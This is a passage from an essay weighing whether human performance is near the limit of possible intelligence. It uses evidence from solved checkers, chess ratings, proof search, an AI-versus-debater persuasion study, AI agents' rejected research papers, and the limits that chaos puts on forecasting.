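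Towell's main objection, which also applies to Deutsch's view, is that notes can't make up for a small working memory. Someone who has 500 variables in a notebook and can think about seven at a time has about 1.5 × 10^15 groups of seven to consider. Checking one group a second would take 47 million years.

Even that might not be enough. If a light is on exactly when an odd number of 20 switches are on, someone who watches only 19 of the switches learns nothing about the light, because the last switch can always reverse the answer. A person who suspects the rule can easily check it by counting with a pencil, so the difficulty lies in finding the rule.

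Towell cites protein folding as a real case of this kind. A protein is a chain of small units that folds into a shape, and each unit's position depends on many others. Researchers worked for decades on predicting these shapes before AlphaFold, a neural network from DeepMind, learned to do it well. Towell says the network takes all the interactions into account at once, which no person can do.

Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is one of the tools he has in mind, since people designed it and use it. This is a fair reply if the question is what civilisation can achieve, but if the question is how minds compare, it largely concedes that a system can outdo the human mind alone. A notebook records its owner's thoughts, but AlphaFold finds patterns that its owners have never thought of and often can't follow. If such tools count as part of human intelligence, so would a superintelligence that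 people built and consulted.

Towell also uses the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that people can be near the optimum only on problems like those their ancestors faced. The theorem is weak support here too, but his argument works as long as human minds are badly suited to some real problems, and protein folding seems to be one.

### Checkers and chess

For a few games, we know the limit of how well anyone can play. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved in *Checkers Is Solved* that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The game has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. Their computers worked backwards from the end of the game to calculate the correct result for all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. Other programs searched forwards from the opening until every line of play needed for the proof reached one of those positions.

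The best players had already come close to perfect play. Grandmasters had suspected for decades that the game was a draw. When the researchers compared the main lines of their proof with human analysis, they found only unimportant mistakes in the human work. Marion Tinsley, a mathematics professor and long-time world champion, lost just three games between 1950 and 1991.

Tinsley once told the checkers program Chinook that it would regret the move it had just made. Chinook resigned 26 moves later. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), Schaeffer later found that Tinsley had picked the only strategy that could win from there, and had seen the win 64 moves ahead.

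Tinsley's record of only three losses may make him look closer to perfect than he was, because a mistake doesn't lose the game if the opponent fails to notice it. Schaeffer and colleagues say he occasionally made losing oversights, and some checkers positions are too hard for any human. In one position with ten pieces, the winning side needs 279 moves, counting both players' moves, to force the win. Tinsley himself compared playing checkers to "looking into a bottomless well" (The Wilson Quarterly, 2008). Still, from the normal starting position, a perfect program could not have beaten him unless he made a mistake, and he very rarely did.

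Chess also has a ceiling, since every position has a correct result, but the best humans are well below it. Chess players use Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players. If a player's opponent is rated D points higher, the player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For a gap of 750 points, this gives 1/76, or 1.3 percent. The weaker player could expect about one draw in 38 games and would lose the rest.

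The real gap may be larger. Magnus Carlsen leads the human rankings at 2804 and is the only player above 2800, according to Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026). The testing group CCRL (2026) rates the chess program Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in fast games. If the two ratings were on the same scale, the gap would be 988 points, and Carlsen could expect about one draw in 150 games. CCRL (2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4103 in Chess960, a version of chess that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, and on the same assumption Carlsen could expect one draw in nearly 900 games.

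The human and program ratings are not on the same scale, however. The formula uses only rating differences, so adding 500 points to every program's rating wouldn't change the predictions for games between programs. Measuring the gap between humans and programs requires games between them, and top players hardly ever play programs in rated games. The playing conditions also differ. Banks (2026) explains in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* that CCRL adjusts its time limits to the speed of an Intel i7-4770K desktop processor. A program on faster hardware would be stronger. Nobody doubts that Stockfish would beat Carlsen, but we can't work out from the ratings whether he would draw one game in 40 or one in 900.

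Even when a game's perfect result is known, the best humans may not play close to perfectly. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) showed by computation that Othello, which has about 10^28 possible positions, is also a draw with perfect play. In 2007, Schaeffer and colleagues had already listed an Othello program among those stronger than any human. Checkers may therefore be unusual among solved games in how close its best player came to perfect play.

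### Problems that can always get longer

Multiplication problems, unlike a checkers board, can always be made larger. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by hand takes a million one-digit multiplications. At three seconds each, that is about a month of work without sleep. Someone who made one mistake in every thousand steps would have almost no chance of getting the right answer. A laptop does the whole calculation in well under a thousandth of a second and can also multiply numbers with a million digits.

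A good student and a laptop would both score 100 percent on an exam of two-digit multiplications, because the exam is too easy to show how much better the laptop is at multiplying. The same can happen with any fixed test, including the benchmarks on which people and AI systems now get similar scores.

Searching for proofs is more like multiplication than checkers. The solution of checkers is itself a proof, which required searching about 10^14 positions. A person who examined one position a second would need about three million years. In 1976, computers helped to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Schaeffer and colleagues recall that some mathematicians distrusted that proof because nobody had verified it by human methods.

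Research mathematics combines this kind of search with choosing definitions and noticing which questions are worth asking. Machines have a clear advantage wherever a program can check the result, since a system can discard a million failures and keep one success. For example, AlphaEvolve uses a language model to propose programs, tests them automatically and builds on the best. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which surveys such systems, notes reported improvements from AlphaEvolve on mathematical and computing tasks. No automatic test can tell whether a definition is fruitful. There may also be plenty of room to improve on the best humans in that part of mathematics, but success at searching for proofs is weak evidence for it.

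### Persuasion against world champions

Persuasion has no perfect score to measure people against, so the best evidence comes from contests between people and AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and two other universities.

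In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers selected another group by holding a four-round tournament with 1,154 ordinary people and inviting roughly the best tenth. They also hired canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had a median experience of about 10,000 conversations.

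| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, 43 of the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance. No individual in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average.

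AI also raised more money than canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

The most interesting result for the equivalence claim is that the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Under those limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

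A believer in equivalence would expect this result, because the AI seems to have won by working faster, and at equal speed it was no better than the best debaters. But the tie was between particular AI models and particular people, and nothing suggests that either side had reached the best argument possible in 50 words. The AI also keeps its advantage in practice, because debaters can't type six times faster.

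Adding more claims may not help indefinitely. Tripling the number of claims, from 12 to 37, came with a gain of about four points. If that pattern continued, another tripling would add about four more, but few people would read over 100 claims in a quarter of an hour. Listeners' existing views may also limit persuasion. Of those who began by opposing a policy, 48 percent ended up supporting it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the human groups.

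Both effects had also faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. They found no lasting effect on donations. All the conversations were between strangers, in text, with people paid to take part, and a trusted friend or a speaker in the room might do better against an AI. There appears to be a good deal of room to outdo humans at persuasion within one conversation, but much less over a year.

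### Research papers that the experts rejected

AI systems have done worse at open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from the data a model was built for. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Members of the teams that wrote the papers, who had spent months on the same problems, reviewed the results.

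Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and further money for experiments. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired their own computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The papers were still poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, one received a 2 and the other a 1. The agents had started with ideas much like those of the human teams, but gave them up after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When their own AI reviewers repeatedly told them that the papers weren't good enough, the agents added caveats instead of changing direction. Both spent less than half of their money for the language model.

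The reviewers knew a machine had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Conference reviews are unreliable even without such biases. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But scores of 1 and 2 are far from the borderline, and the agents' own AI reviewers had found many of the same faults. A repeat on one question with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar results.

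Two papers are a small sample, and developers have released stronger models since. The experiment shows what two systems could do in mid-2026, but it provides little evidence of how good research could become. It does help show where the difficulty lies. Kirgis and colleagues cite several cases in which agents beat human experts at improving a score, such as the training speed of a small language model, but the agents in their own experiment failed at deciding what would count as an answer and when to start again.

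Some parts of science therefore seem to resemble proof search, where there is a clear test of success and people are not near the limit. But no machine is clearly better than the best scientists at choosing questions and judging evidence, so we can't directly measure how much improvement is possible there.

### A test of equivalence

AI progress has so far been very uneven across fields. Chinook was much stronger than every human checkers player by 1996, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, but three decades later AI agents still couldn't write an acceptable research paper on either of two questions. If all abilities at the top level were equivalent, a system that passed the best humans in one field should soon pass them in others.

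Chinook arguably doesn't count against equivalence, because it could only play checkers and the claim is about general minds. Language models are a better test, because one model can argue about politics, write code and plan experiments. In the persuasion experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 raised three times as much money as professional canvassers. But Claude Opus 4.8, a later model in the same series, wrote the papers that the experts rejected.

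In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect this pattern to continue. They argue that AI will be superhuman in some fields and below human level in others, and that even within one field it may combine great insight with mistakes few people would make.

The defender's best reply uses the experiment with the slowed-down AI. If the model only tied with the debaters at equal speed, perhaps it surpasses the best humans only in speed and has no superior ability that should have carried over to research. Its research failures might also come from poor instructions or poor time management, which developers could fix without making the model more intelligent. People's abilities are uneven too, and a world champion debater would probably write a bad paper on machine learning.

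The comparison with people is less convincing than it sounds, because a debater is bad at machine learning mainly for lack of study, whereas the models had trained on enormous amounts of text in both fields. Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence gives a better explanation. Developers can easily train models to be skilled where there is plenty of data and a quick way to score success, but they can't yet do so for research judgement. If this explanation is right, a high level in one field doesn't guarantee a high level in another, which counts against the strong form of equivalence.

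The defender could narrow the claim and say that equivalence begins only when a machine matches the best humans at everything. No current result could count against that version, but it also doesn't apply to current machines, which are far ahead of the best humans in some fields and behind them in others.

### What the world will not allow

On some tasks, such as forecasting, the world limits how well any mind can perform. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. If an event has a 70 percent chance of happening and no available information would improve that estimate, a perfect forecaster says 70 percent and gets an average score of 0.21. Someone who says 60 percent averages 0.22, and someone who always says 50 percent averages 0.25. The forecaster who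 says 60 percent has therefore made three quarters of the possible improvement over always saying 50 percent.

Hackenburg and colleagues note that "superforecasters" consistently do better than their peers in prediction tournaments. How much better a machine could be depends on how much of the uncertainty comes from ignorance. If a better forecaster could learn something that raised the 70 percent to 95 percent, the average score would fall to about 0.05. No amount of intelligence would improve a forecast of a fair coin toss.

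Chaos makes many events more like coin tosses as they get further away. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially:

error after t days = initial error × 2^(t/d),

where d is the number of days an error takes to double. If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend a forecast by only 20 days, and measurements a million times more accurate by 40. In the real atmosphere, the smallest errors grow fastest, so the gain is smaller still. A superintelligence with today's weather instruments could use the data better than we do, but it couldn't say whether it will rain in London on a given afternoon next year.

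An AI might not need to predict a chaotic system in detail to act on it. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without predicting the weather, by responding to each change in temperature. An AI could similarly make frequent small corrections, or plan for several outcomes at once. It could also predict averages, such as how much rain London gets in a typical winter.

Strategy in war, politics or business resembles chess in that a player who is slightly better at every decision can build up a decisive advantage. Suppose each decision is an independent contest that the better player wins 51 percent of the time. The better player has hardly any advantage in one contest, but has about a 98 percent chance of winning the majority of 10,000. Real strategists seldom get 10,000 similar decisions, and they act on incomplete or false information. A superhuman strategist's advantage would therefore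 probably be clearest in fast, repeated contests such as trading, and least clear in a single war.

Experiments that can't be hurried, such as trials of five-year survival, set another limit. Better design can reduce the number of experiments needed, but an experiment with two possible results can at best halve the number of remaining explanations, so finding the right one among a million takes at least 20 experiments. A team that needs 40 could be at most twice as efficient, while a team that needs 4,000 because it keeps testing ideas a better scientist would have ruled out has far more room to improve.

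Prediction can sometimes replace an experiment. Biologists often used to spend months finding the shape of one protein in a laboratory, and AlphaFold can now predict many protein shapes in minutes. But it learned from shapes that laboratories had measured over several decades. Where nobody has collected such data, an AI would have to collect it first.

Chollet made a broader version of this argument in an earlier essay. *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* summarises his view as being that our environment, not our brain, now limits our intelligence, and that most human intelligence lies in our tools and culture. The history of science partly supports him, since people have learned an enormous amount in the past 400 years with much the same brains. But if better tools keep raising what the same brains can achieve, the best human performance so far is well below the best possible. An AI would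 start with the same tools and could help build better ones, so it would not have to stop where people have, though it would have to wait for some experiments.
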